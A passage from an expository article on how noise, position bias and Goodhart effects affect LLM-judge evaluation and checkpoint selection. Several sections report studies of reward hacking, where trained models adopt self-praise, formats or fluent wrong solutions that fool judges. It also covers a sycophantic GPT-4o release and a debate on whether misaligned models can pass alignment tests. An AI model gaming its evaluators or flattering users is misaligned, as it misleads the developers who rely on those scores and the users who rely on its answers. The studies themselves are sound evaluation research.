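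As two models converge, the quality difference q gets closer to zero on more prompts, so even a small position bias b can decide the verdict. Randomness in the judge has a similar effect. If b is half the standard deviation of that randomness, the chance that swapping the two responses changes the verdict is 7% when q is two standard deviations, 33% when q is one, and 57% when q is zero.

Zhang and Fan's comparisons fit this explanation. Reversals made up 11.8% to 12.5% of pairs when one version was clearly preferred, and 14.6% to 21.5% when the two were nearly even. The size of the effect is uncertain because they had only seven comparisons. But *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which covered 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations, also found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap. A smaller analysis of scientific papers, in *Language Models Should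 be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025), found only a weak effect in the same direction.

Close models are harder to compare because the gap between them is smaller and more of their pairs are indecisive, though the smaller gap matters far more. With 10% indecisive pairs, going from a 60% win rate to 55% raises the number of prompts needed from 222 to 874. If indecisive pairs also rise to 20%, the comparison needs another 109.

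The choice of judge can matter more than that. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges that had to name a winner, and their reversal rates ranged from 24% to 53%. At a 55% win rate, telling two checkpoints apart would take about 1,030 prompts with the lowest reversal rate and 1,670 with the highest.

Reversals also tend to increase when the items are harder to judge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured 16 judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, where the better answer is the objectively correct one. The median reversal rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%, while two of the newest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reversed less often on the harder set. JudgeBench is hard because errors in mathematics or code are difficult to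 spot, not because the answers are equally good, so these figures don't directly predict what happens with similar checkpoints. But the rate varies enough between benchmarks that a team should measure η on its own prompts before using the table.

### Running the same judge again

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how much a fixed judge's verdicts vary between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared ten models with the standard references on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. It judged the same stored answers ten times, with its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. Two runs disagreed on about 5% of comparisons. The verdict changed at least once in one in eight comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

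These changes mostly averaged out. The leader, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs. But when Ayyagari resampled the prompts as well as the runs, six of the nine pairs of neighbors on the Arena-Hard leaderboard and four of the nine on AlpacaEval were too close to order with 95% confidence.

Resampling only the prompts gave the same two counts, so a perfectly repeatable judge would have left just as many places unresolved. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, yet seven of its nine adjacent pairs were unresolved. A less stable judge can still change the ranking of nearly tied models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in about half of all pairs of runs. The study kept the ten models' answers fixed, so it doesn't measure the variation from generating new ones.

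*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found more inconsistency on closely matched answers. Two older judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability. Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers, so some of this variation is position bias.

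#### Repeats or new prompts

Eleven judgments per prompt are rarely the best use of judge calls if more prompts are available. Suppose each checkpoint writes one answer per prompt and the budget allows B = N·R judgments per checkpoint. The variance of the gap is then

Var(gap) = (R · (σ_P² + σ_A²) + σ_J²) / B

This is smallest at R = 1, so judging 1,100 prompts once gives a more precise result than judging 100 prompts 11 times. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge. Asking every question three times led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls first for new questions and then for alternative wordings.

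Repeats make sense when prompts are scarce or answers are expensive, as in software tasks that take a model hours. If producing the answers to one prompt costs g times as much as judging them once, the best number of judgments is

R = √(g · σ_J² / (σ_P² + σ_A²))

If the judge's variance is a fifth of the other two variances combined, R is 2 when g is 20, and one judgment is enough when g is 5 or less.

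### Fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next

Scores also rise and fall during training for reasons that have little to do with lasting improvement. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this on benchmarks with known answers, not with judges. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, spanned 1.7 percentage points.

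If the fluctuations are normal and independent, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The final checkpoints of two equally good training runs would then differ by a point or more about 9% of the time.

Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal and noise as follows:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoints' scores / mean score

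Signal is measured across the final checkpoints of different models trained with similar amounts of computation, and noise is measured within single runs. Dividing both by the mean makes benchmarks with different scales comparable.

One study tested whether a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio predicts how often small models rank training data sets in the same order as larger models. It used models trained on 25 data sets and compared the rankings from models with 60 to 750 million parameters with those from models with 1 billion, for each pair of data sets. Across benchmarks, the share of pairs ranked in the same order had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio. Signal alone and noise alone predicted this share poorly.

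This supports the earlier point that an error matters only relative to the differences a team wants to detect. But the study counted a decision as correct if the larger models' results put the data sets in the same order on the same benchmark, which doesn't show that the benchmark measures what people value. The study also compares data sets across runs, while choosing a checkpoint means comparing versions within one run.

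Using more questions did not always improve the signal-to-noise ratio. A selection of 16 subjects from MMLU had a higher ratio than the full test, and it improved decision accuracy by 2.6 points. A finer score helped on many benchmarks. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, scoring by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, instead of by pass or fail, raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8.

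#### Averaging checkpoints

Heineman and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging the scores of each run's last few checkpoints. For the average of all 30 benchmarks, this raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3%. On single benchmarks, accuracy mostly changed by a point or less, and sometimes it fell. At almost every stage of training, averaging also helped predict which run would finish ahead.

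*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* contains an example with a larger benefit. Two training runs started from the same checkpoint, and one scored higher on SWE-bench Verified throughout. In a paired test on single checkpoints, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. If all the noise had been independent between checkpoints, averaging would have raised it to about 3.8, so most of the noise averaged out.

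A team comparing two training recipes can treat all of this fluctuation as noise, but a team choosing a checkpoint can't, because some of it may reflect real differences between neighboring checkpoints. Averaging scores across checkpoints smooths out real peaks along with false ones. Scoring the same checkpoints on a second set of prompts helps to distinguish them, since peaks caused by the choice of prompts should mostly disappear.

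A smooth training curve can also be misleading, because every point on it uses the same questions. A different set of questions might rank the checkpoints differently, and the curve would not show this. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, calls performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

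### Errors that more prompts do not remove

So far, the calculations have assumed that the judge would prefer the better checkpoint if it saw enough prompts. Suppose checkpoint A is truly better by half a point, but the judge likes B's style and consistently gives it one extra point. The measured gap then averages half a point in B's favor. If the standard error is 2 points with 100 prompts, more prompts have this effect:

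| Prompts | Standard error (points) | Chance that the worse checkpoint scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 60% |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 99% |

More prompts make the team more confident in the wrong choice. Messing shows a related problem in Chatbot Arena data. The 95% confidence intervals that count only variation between items contain the true value less often as the number of items grows, because they narrow around a value that depends on which judge and instruction wording the evaluator happened to use.

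In Messing's variance formula, adding judges reduces the variance due to the judge, and adding wordings reduces the variance due to wording. Adding prompts reduces neither. Even with several judges, though, any bias they all share will remain.

Only some of this error affects the choice of a checkpoint. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in strictness between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance of MT-Bench scores in the default set-up. Strictness mostly cancels if one judge scores both checkpoints, but the extra point for B's style remains because only B receives it.

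Repeated judging won't reveal such a bias either. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict (test–retest reliability of 0.992), yet it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Swapping the answers exposes a preference for a position and balances it between the checkpoints, but a preference for one checkpoint's style remains because the style moves with the answer.

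## When training changes what the judge misreads

A judge that overrates long answers does little harm while all the checkpoints write answers of about the same length. But fine-tuning can change the length, tone or formatting of a model's answers while barely changing their quality. The judge's error then grows or shrinks steadily over the run, and averaging over more prompts will not remove it.

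Suppose a judge's score for a model equals the model's true quality plus one point for every 100 words in its average answer, with no random error. Between two checkpoints in a training run, quality falls by 0.5 points and the average answer grows by 100 words. The score rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, so a team choosing by score would keep the later checkpoint, even though it is worse.

The same judge can do very well in a validation across companies. Here three invented companies have each saved three checkpoints:

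| Company | Checkpoint | True quality | Words per answer | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | early | 80.0 | 300 | 83.0 |
| A | middle | 79.5 | 400 | 83.5 |
| A | late | 79.0 | 500 | 84.0 |
| B | early | 60.0 | 300 | 63.0 |
| B | middle | 59.5 | 400 | 63.5 |
| B | late | 59.0 | 500 | 64.0 |
| C | early | 40.0 | 300 | 43.0 |
| C | middle | 39.5 | 400 | 43.5 |
| C | late | 39.0 | 500 | 44.0 |

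The correlation between quality and score is 0.999 across all nine rows but −1 within each company. Validation usually uses one version of each company's model, and here the judge orders the three models correctly whichever versions are chosen.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds in the pooled data reverses within the groups. It arises here because quality differs by 20 points between companies but by only half a point between neighboring checkpoints, so the pooled scores mostly reflect ability, while scores within a run mostly reflect length. Range restriction would only weaken the correlation, whereas in this table a checkpoint that is one point better scores one point lower.

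### How much drift reverses the order

Let L be the average answer length in hundreds of words and b the number of points the judge adds per hundred words, so that S = Q + b·L. If quality and length have correlation ρ within the pool, the correlation between score and quality is

r = (σ_Q + b·ρ·σ_L) / √(σ_Q² + b²·σ_L² + 2·b·ρ·σ_Q·σ_L)

The numerator determines the sign. It is negative when longer answers tend to be worse and b·|ρ|·σ_L is larger than σ_Q. The table uses b = 1. Among different companies' models, the standard deviation is 10 points for quality and 200 words for length. Within the run, the standard deviations are half a point and 100 words.

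| Correlation of quality and length (ρ) | r across companies | r within the run |
|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| −0.6 | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| −0.9 | 0.99 | −0.68 |

A developer who sees only the middle column can't tell these four judges apart.

As long as quality and length are jointly normal, recovery still equals r when r is negative, and a larger pool then makes the choice worse. At ρ = −0.9, the top scorer is on average 0.52 points worse than a random pick among ten independent candidates and 0.78 points worse among 60.

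Length is a convenient example because it is easy to measure and AlpacaEval already corrects for it. A team can't do the same for a trait that nobody has thought to measure.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimizing a proxy can break its link with the goal, and notes that they often occur together.

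| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise | The winner's curse |
| Extremal | Optimization moves candidates to where the old relation no longer holds | Longer answers are better up to a point, and training goes past it |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy breaks its relation to the goal | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not inform anyone |
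| Adversarial | An agent with different goals breaks the relation | A capable model deliberately produces what the judge overrates |

The worked example is mainly a causal failure, because training lengthened the answers directly without adding whatever makes good answers long. It would become an extremal failure if the answers grew far longer than any the judge had been checked on.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as the easiest to counter, because Bayes' rule gives the right correction. Shrinking a winner's lead towards the average is one such correction. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply once optimization leaves the typical range, and data from ordinary candidates may be no help in predicting that change.

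In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the proxy further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the distribution of the discrepancy between the goal and the proxy. The strong form is more likely when this distribution has long tails, so that very large discrepancies occasionally occur.

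The best-known early measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and it gives each answer a score. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its labels. They then sought high scores from a small reward model, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. With both methods, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

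For best-of-n selection, the large model's score followed

R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise cannot produce the fall, because with such noise a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. They attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful for longer. The experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. Their "truth" was itself a reward model, so they cannot show where either the proxy or that "truth" differs from real human judgment.

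### When the judge's scores are the training reward

A change in style that happens to please the judge could be an accident of training. It is much more likely if training rewarded the judge's scores in the first place. Developers now do this for many tasks without an answer key by giving the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria to grade against. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as

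score = true reward + bias + noise

Noise in the judge's scores averages out over many answers, but training can increase their average bias. Reward hacking occurs when this bias grows while the true reward stagnates or falls.

Nobody can observe the three terms separately in ordinary training, so the researchers added a bias of their own. One judge graded answers against the rubric. A second added 0.5 to the grade if it found a particular superficial feature, which was a set of words, a format, a tone or self-praise, depending on the run. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction following and on health questions, once with each feature, for a total of eight runs. In six of them, the rubric grade eventually stalled or fell while the combined score kept rising. In the other two, the model never picked up the feature, probably because it was too rare to begin with.

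The hacking began anywhere between step 68 and step 478. It began after step 450 in the two runs where early answers with the feature were clearly less likely to be good (odds ratios of 0.53 and 0.57). It began by step 301 in the runs where the feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones (odds ratios of 0.86 to 1.09). Six runs are a small sample, but hacking seems to start sooner with features that accompany good answers early in training, and such features look harmless in an early check of the judge.

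After training on instruction following, the versions scored as follows on IFBench, which tests whether answers obey precise instructions, and on the judge-scored Arena-Hard:

| Version | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Rubric grade only | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

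All five versions come from one base model, so choosing among them resembles a choice developers face. A team choosing by Arena-Hard would keep the version that follows instructions worst. The gaps on Arena-Hard are small enough that chance could explain much of the order, and the two benchmarks measure different things. Still, Arena-Hard scores showed almost no sign of a loss of up to ten points on IFBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of the habits that training reinforced.

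On HealthBench, the three versions trained with a bonus scored 36.1 to 44.4, compared with 47.4 for the version trained on the rubric grade alone. Two of them still scored slightly above the starting model's 42.8. Hacking can therefore occur alongside a real improvement over the starting model, and a team that compares only the first and last checkpoints might miss the hacking.

The change is easier to see by comparing answers from early and late in the run than by inspecting late answers alone. The researchers built an agent that compared early and late answers in the training logs, without access to the separate rubric grade. It located the start of the hacking to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed it in three of the six runs.

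#### Judges' own mistakes

The biases in that study were artificial, but a judge's natural mistakes can have the same effect. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics. The reward was a judge's confidence that a solution was correct, and the judge had no answer key. The table gives results for the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) over 150 steps. AUC, measured before training, is the chance that the judge scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Acceptance is how often the judge accepted the model's answers to 200 held-out problems.

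| Judge | AUC before training | Acceptance, start to end | Accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |

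A team that chose between the first and last checkpoints by acceptance would keep the last one in all seven rows. That checkpoint was less accurate in six rows and no better in the seventh, although Llama 3.1 8B's three-point drop could be due to chance. Most of the wrong answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions with a mistake.

Wang also ran the same training but rewarded correct answers. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points on a test of 500 problems. The smaller model showed no clear gain, but its accuracy stayed near 32%, so the training procedure alone does not explain the falls to 2% and 9%.

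Training tended to fool better judges less. Across 12 combinations of judge and model, the judge's AUC before training had a rank correlation of −0.69 with how thoroughly training came to fool it. The 95% interval is wide (−0.94 to −0.14), and the models are tiny by current standards. Checking a judge before training is therefore informative, but a judge with an AUC of 0.84 still accepted 91% of answers when only 25% were right.

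### Benchmark scores and training outcomes

Developers choose reward models by how well they match human preferences or identify correct answers on benchmarks. These benchmark scores poorly predict what happens when a reward model guides training.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that write out a judgment before choosing the better answer, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. Their accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks: respectively, 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE-Preference. Each then supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter model in a separate run. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the average score on tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation collapsed with RRM-32B, while it kept improving with Qwen3-14B.

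To find the difference, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro check the written judgments for whether each correct verdict rested on the right reason, such as a factual error in the losing answer, or on something superficial, such as bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on a wrong reason, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. A verdict based on bullet points can be right about existing answers, because good content and tidy formatting often go together in them. Once training rewards bullet points, the model uses more of them, and the content need not improve.

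They also propose a fidelity score, the share of cases in which both the verdict and the reason are right. Fidelity had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with training outcomes, depending on the benchmark, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. These figures appear to come from just seven reward models, and RRM-32B strongly influences them. Without it, the published averages give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy, so fidelity still does better, but accuracy also looks useful. The more robust result is that one reward model with ordinary benchmark scores ruined a training run, and that the reasons it gave for its verdicts were a warning sign.

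Lai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B to give more correct verdicts, without checking the reasons it gave. Its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons rose too, from 40.0% to 46.9%.

#### Strong reward models with the same result

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 17 reward models to train one starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Twelve of the reward models came from the same family as the starting model and had learned from similar prompts.

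| Reward models | Benchmark score | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Eight strong ones, same family | 55.5 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| A ninth, same family | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Three weak ones, same family | 41.4, 22.1, 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| Three from another family | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two trained on other prompts | 65.8, 67.1 | 58.5, 57.0 |

Across the twelve reward models from the same family, benchmark score correlates with training outcome at about 0.88. Among the eight strong ones, the correlation is about −0.2, and the lowest-scoring of the eight produced the best result. The outcomes of these eight are only 1.2 points apart, so the negative sign means little. The benchmark can identify a bad reward model but doesn't help in choosing among these good ones.

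Part of the reason may be that Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several settings for each reward model. This hides any decline later in a run and may make the outcomes look more alike than they were. The three highest-scoring reward models, all from another family, produced some of the worst results, so a team that chose from the top of the leaderboard would have gained little over its starting model.

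The benchmark predicted selection much better. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers the models picked from 16 candidates. That sample includes very weak reward models, which raises the correlation.

#### Why accuracy is not enough

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that does not depend on biased judges. A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart it scores the answers that the model in training is likely to write. If those answers all get nearly the same score, training will be very slow, even if the ranking is perfect.

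They measure the spread by the variance of the scores and prove that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound that grows as

variance^(−1/3)

An eightfold reduction in variance therefore doubles the minimum time. So training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a much less accurate one that has higher variance can be faster, at least for a while. The variance also depends on the model being trained, so a reward model that works well for one starting model may work poorly for another.

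Razin and colleagues compared six reward models in an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, again using another reward model to measure true reward. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is largely due to one of the six reward models, which they had deliberately made perfectly accurate but with low variance. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because less accurate reward models are usually easier to hack.

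Five of the six differed in where their training examples came from, and these repeat the pattern seen with judges:

| Share of training prompts with answers from the model to be trained | Accuracy on other models' answers | Accuracy on that model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

Of the five reward models, the one that did best on answers from a varied collection of models did worst on answers from the one model that mattered. A test on the varied answers would have ranked last the reward model that did best on that one model's answers.

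Variance matters much less when a team only selects. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, however small the gaps between its scores. Their result helps explain why a reward model's benchmark scores predict its performance in selection better than in training, but it gives no reason to distrust an accurate judge for selection.

### Choosing among finished models

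Alignment researchers have debated whether it is safer to select with a test than to train on it. Their example is a test for whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose 10% of a team's training methods produce an aligned model, and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass the test. The team keeps training new models, each with a randomly chosen method, until one passes. Of all attempts, 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% are aligned and pass, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% are misaligned and pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

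Now suppose the team rewards passing the test during training, and a small change is enough for a misaligned model to pass. Training will probably produce that change, so nearly every model will pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned will fall back to 10%. A good test is therefore worth keeping out of training and using only at the end.

One objection is that selection helps little when the base rate is low. If only 1% of methods work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. The attempts may also not be independent. Methods devised by the same community might nearly all work or nearly all fail, in which case each failed test is evidence that the remaining methods are bad too.

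A published reply challenges the conclusion itself. It starts from Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds after passing = odds before testing × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes)

In the example, this gives odds of 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a 50% chance. Training on the test can reduce the ratio to 1, which makes the test useless, but it might also improve the odds before testing. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the team would do better than the 50% it gets by selecting, even with a useless test. Selection also requires more training. Only 18% of attempts pass, so the team needs between five and six full training runs on average, which few could afford with a large model. The reply doesn't recommend training on every test, however. Its author argues that the net effect depends on the test, and that a good test is best used on trial runs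 to find out which training methods to discard.

Both sides can be right about checkpoints, depending on where the candidates come from. The 50% figure assumes that each attempt is independent. Checkpoints from one run share almost all of their training, so if the run has instilled a habit that fools the judge, most of the later checkpoints probably have it. New runs with different data or rewards provide candidates that are more independent. A search that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next is between selecting and training, since each round starts from candidates that scored well on the proxy in the last.

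#### A limit on the pressure from selection

Choosing one of n candidates can make a defect at most n times as likely, however much the judge overrates it. Suppose a share p of candidates has the defect. The winner can have it only if at least one candidate does, and the chance of that is at most n·p. If one candidate in 1,000 has the defect, choosing among 60 raises the risk to at most 6%.

For independent candidates without ties, the effect of selection has an exact form. Selection multiplies the probability of a candidate at percentile u of the judge's scores by n·u^(n−1), which never exceeds n. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives the KL divergence:

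KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 3.1 for 60 candidates and only 10.0 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because each step starts from the model that the last step produced. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They warn against using divergence to compare the two methods, since some changes to the model increase it without affecting the score. The two methods also use very different amounts of feedback. Choosing among 60 checkpoints uses 60 average scores a single time. In the mathematics experiments, the judge scored 64 answers at every step, or 9,600 over 150 steps, and each batch of scores changed the model.

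The limit depends on the pool of candidates. If they have already trained on the judge's scores, p may no longer be one in 1,000. At p = 90%, n·p is far above 1 and the limit rules out nothing. In the run with OLMo 2 1B as the judge, training caused the failure before any selection took place. By the end, the judge accepted every held-out answer but only 2% were right, so choosing among the last checkpoints by acceptance could not have helped.

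Choosing among versions with a different judge from the one used in training helps only if the second judge does not share the first one's weaknesses. The self-praising model's Arena-Hard scores suggest that the second judge may well share them.

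## What happened when proxies chose among versions from one search

Zhang and Fan's audit, the source of the sample-size formula above, is one of the few published checks of whether a judge had led a team to keep the wrong version. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to answer computer science questions in Chinese, and compared versions by validation loss, overlap with reference answers and a judge's verdicts. Zhang and Fan later tested nine fine-tuned versions and the original model on 1,359 multiple-choice questions about computer science and related mathematics, after checking that no question closely matched the training data.

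Seven of the fine-tuned versions form a chain, in which each round of training built on earlier fine-tuning. The team trained the other two from the base model, using larger batches and more adjustable weights.

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 70.86% |
| First version in the chain | 68.65% |
| Chain, trained only on weak topics | 67.11% |
| Chain, deployed version | 67.92% |
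| Chain, four other versions | 67.48% to 68.43% |
| Retrained from the base model, 2,810 examples | 69.98% |
| Retrained from the base model, 5,025 examples | 70.79% |

On 120 questions about weak topics, the version trained only on those topics had the highest text overlap (0.54, compared with 0.46 for the baseline) and the highest grade from the judge. Yet it lost the most knowledge, 3.75 points overall and 12.3 points on computer networks. There was a hint of this loss on 60 more general questions, where the judge's grade fell from 3.70 to 3.48 out of 5, although text overlap rose slightly.

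The version retrained on 5,025 examples beat the deployed version by 2.87 points. Of the questions that only one version answered correctly, the retrained version got 124 and the deployed version got 85, a split that would be unlikely if the two were equally accurate (p = 0.0084). When the judge compared their open-ended answers to 144 prompts, each version won 61 times and 22 pairs were undecided. The team discarded the retrained version and kept the deployed one.

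The p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhang and Fan compared the deployed version with all nine others, and correcting for those comparisons raises it to about 0.08. The overall pattern is more convincing, since both retrained versions scored above all seven in the chain. It is also not entirely clear which version the judge saw, because the paper identifies the deployed version with one member of the chain but elsewhere lists the two as opponents. Whichever member it was, the retrained version scored at least 2.1 points higher on the questions.

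### Two explanations for the tie

Zhang and Fan attribute the tie to poor resolution. An even split of 122 decisive pairs is compatible with a true win rate between about 41% and 59%, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage.

But the tie may also have been correct. The judge compared explanations written in response to open questions, and a model can forget facts about computer networks while explaining other topics as well as before. In that case, more prompts would only have confirmed the tie, and the team's mistake was not measuring knowledge.

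Another result from the project supports this second explanation. The judge preferred the deployed version to the first version in the chain by 87 to 39, so the test could detect a difference between them. But the deployed version scored 0.7 points lower on the multiple-choice questions, which could be due to chance, so the judge and the questions were evidently measuring different things.

Zhang and Fan's own argument also depends on the tie being real. They call the rejected version Pareto-superior, meaning at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Its open-ended answers must therefore be no worse than the deployed version's, and a test that cannot distinguish 41% from 59% doesn't establish this.

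Poor resolution would still have been a problem even if the judge had measured the right thing. The two versions differed in correctness on 209 of the 1,359 questions, or 15%. On 144 similar prompts, they would differ on about 22, and the better version would win those by roughly 13 to 9. By the sample-size formula, a judge that identified correctness perfectly and called a tie whenever the versions didn't differ in correctness would need about 1,450 prompts. The multiple-choice test took about three minutes per version, so measuring knowledge directly was a much faster remedy than using more prompts.

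Human ratings of the open-ended answers could show which explanation is right, but the study has none, and Zhang and Fan acknowledge that multiple-choice questions cannot replace them. The multiple-choice scores may also overstate the loss of knowledge. Zhang and Fan scored each version by the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D. The base model put all its probability on those letters, but the chained versions put only 85% to 91% there, so they may have lost some accuracy because they handled the format worse.

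#### A missing measurement at OpenAI

OpenAI's May 2025 post *expanding on sycophancy* explains why the company released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. Willison (2025), a software developer, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers. Adding more prompts to the same evaluations would not have helped if none of them measured flattery.

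#### Training examples taken from the test

Zhang and Fan also found a problem with how the deployed version was made. The developers had picked out 39 validation questions with poor answers and generated training examples to correct them. The new version then won 22 to 9 on those questions but only tied, 69 to 71, on all 176 validation questions, so averaging hid the apparent improvement. Part of the 22 to 9 result may come from memorized answers, because the new training data included three exact copies of validation questions and nine other close matches. Such a leak raises only the score of the version trained on it, so the error does not cancel when that version is compared with others.

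#### Different recipes

These results come from one project with one judge, one base model and one subject. The ten versions had different training recipes, so they were probably less alike than neighboring checkpoints of a single run. The recipes changed in several ways at once, so it is hard to say what prevented the loss of knowledge. The developers had a language model check 2,794 of the 5,025 examples against course material, but the checking was probably not the main reason, because the version with 2,810 examples had already recovered most of the loss.

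### A measure of generalization that doesn't pick the best model

A proxy can also fail because it tracks only one part of what makes a model good. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, tested this with small neural networks on biological tasks, such as predicting how well a drug passes through cells or how mutations change a protein. For each task they trained 48 networks with different learning rates, sizes and other settings, and repeated this 20 or 30 times with new networks. In most tasks, the final test data differed systematically from the training data, as often happens when a laboratory applies a model to new molecules.

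Their proxy is the average squared activation of a network's hidden units on a batch of training examples, using the batch where this average is highest. It needs no validation data, and lower values are supposed to be better. They derived it from a bound on the curvature of the loss, because many researchers expect networks to generalize better when curvature is low, meaning that small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

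The generalization gap is the difference between a network's loss in use and its loss on the training data, so

loss in use = training loss + generalization gap

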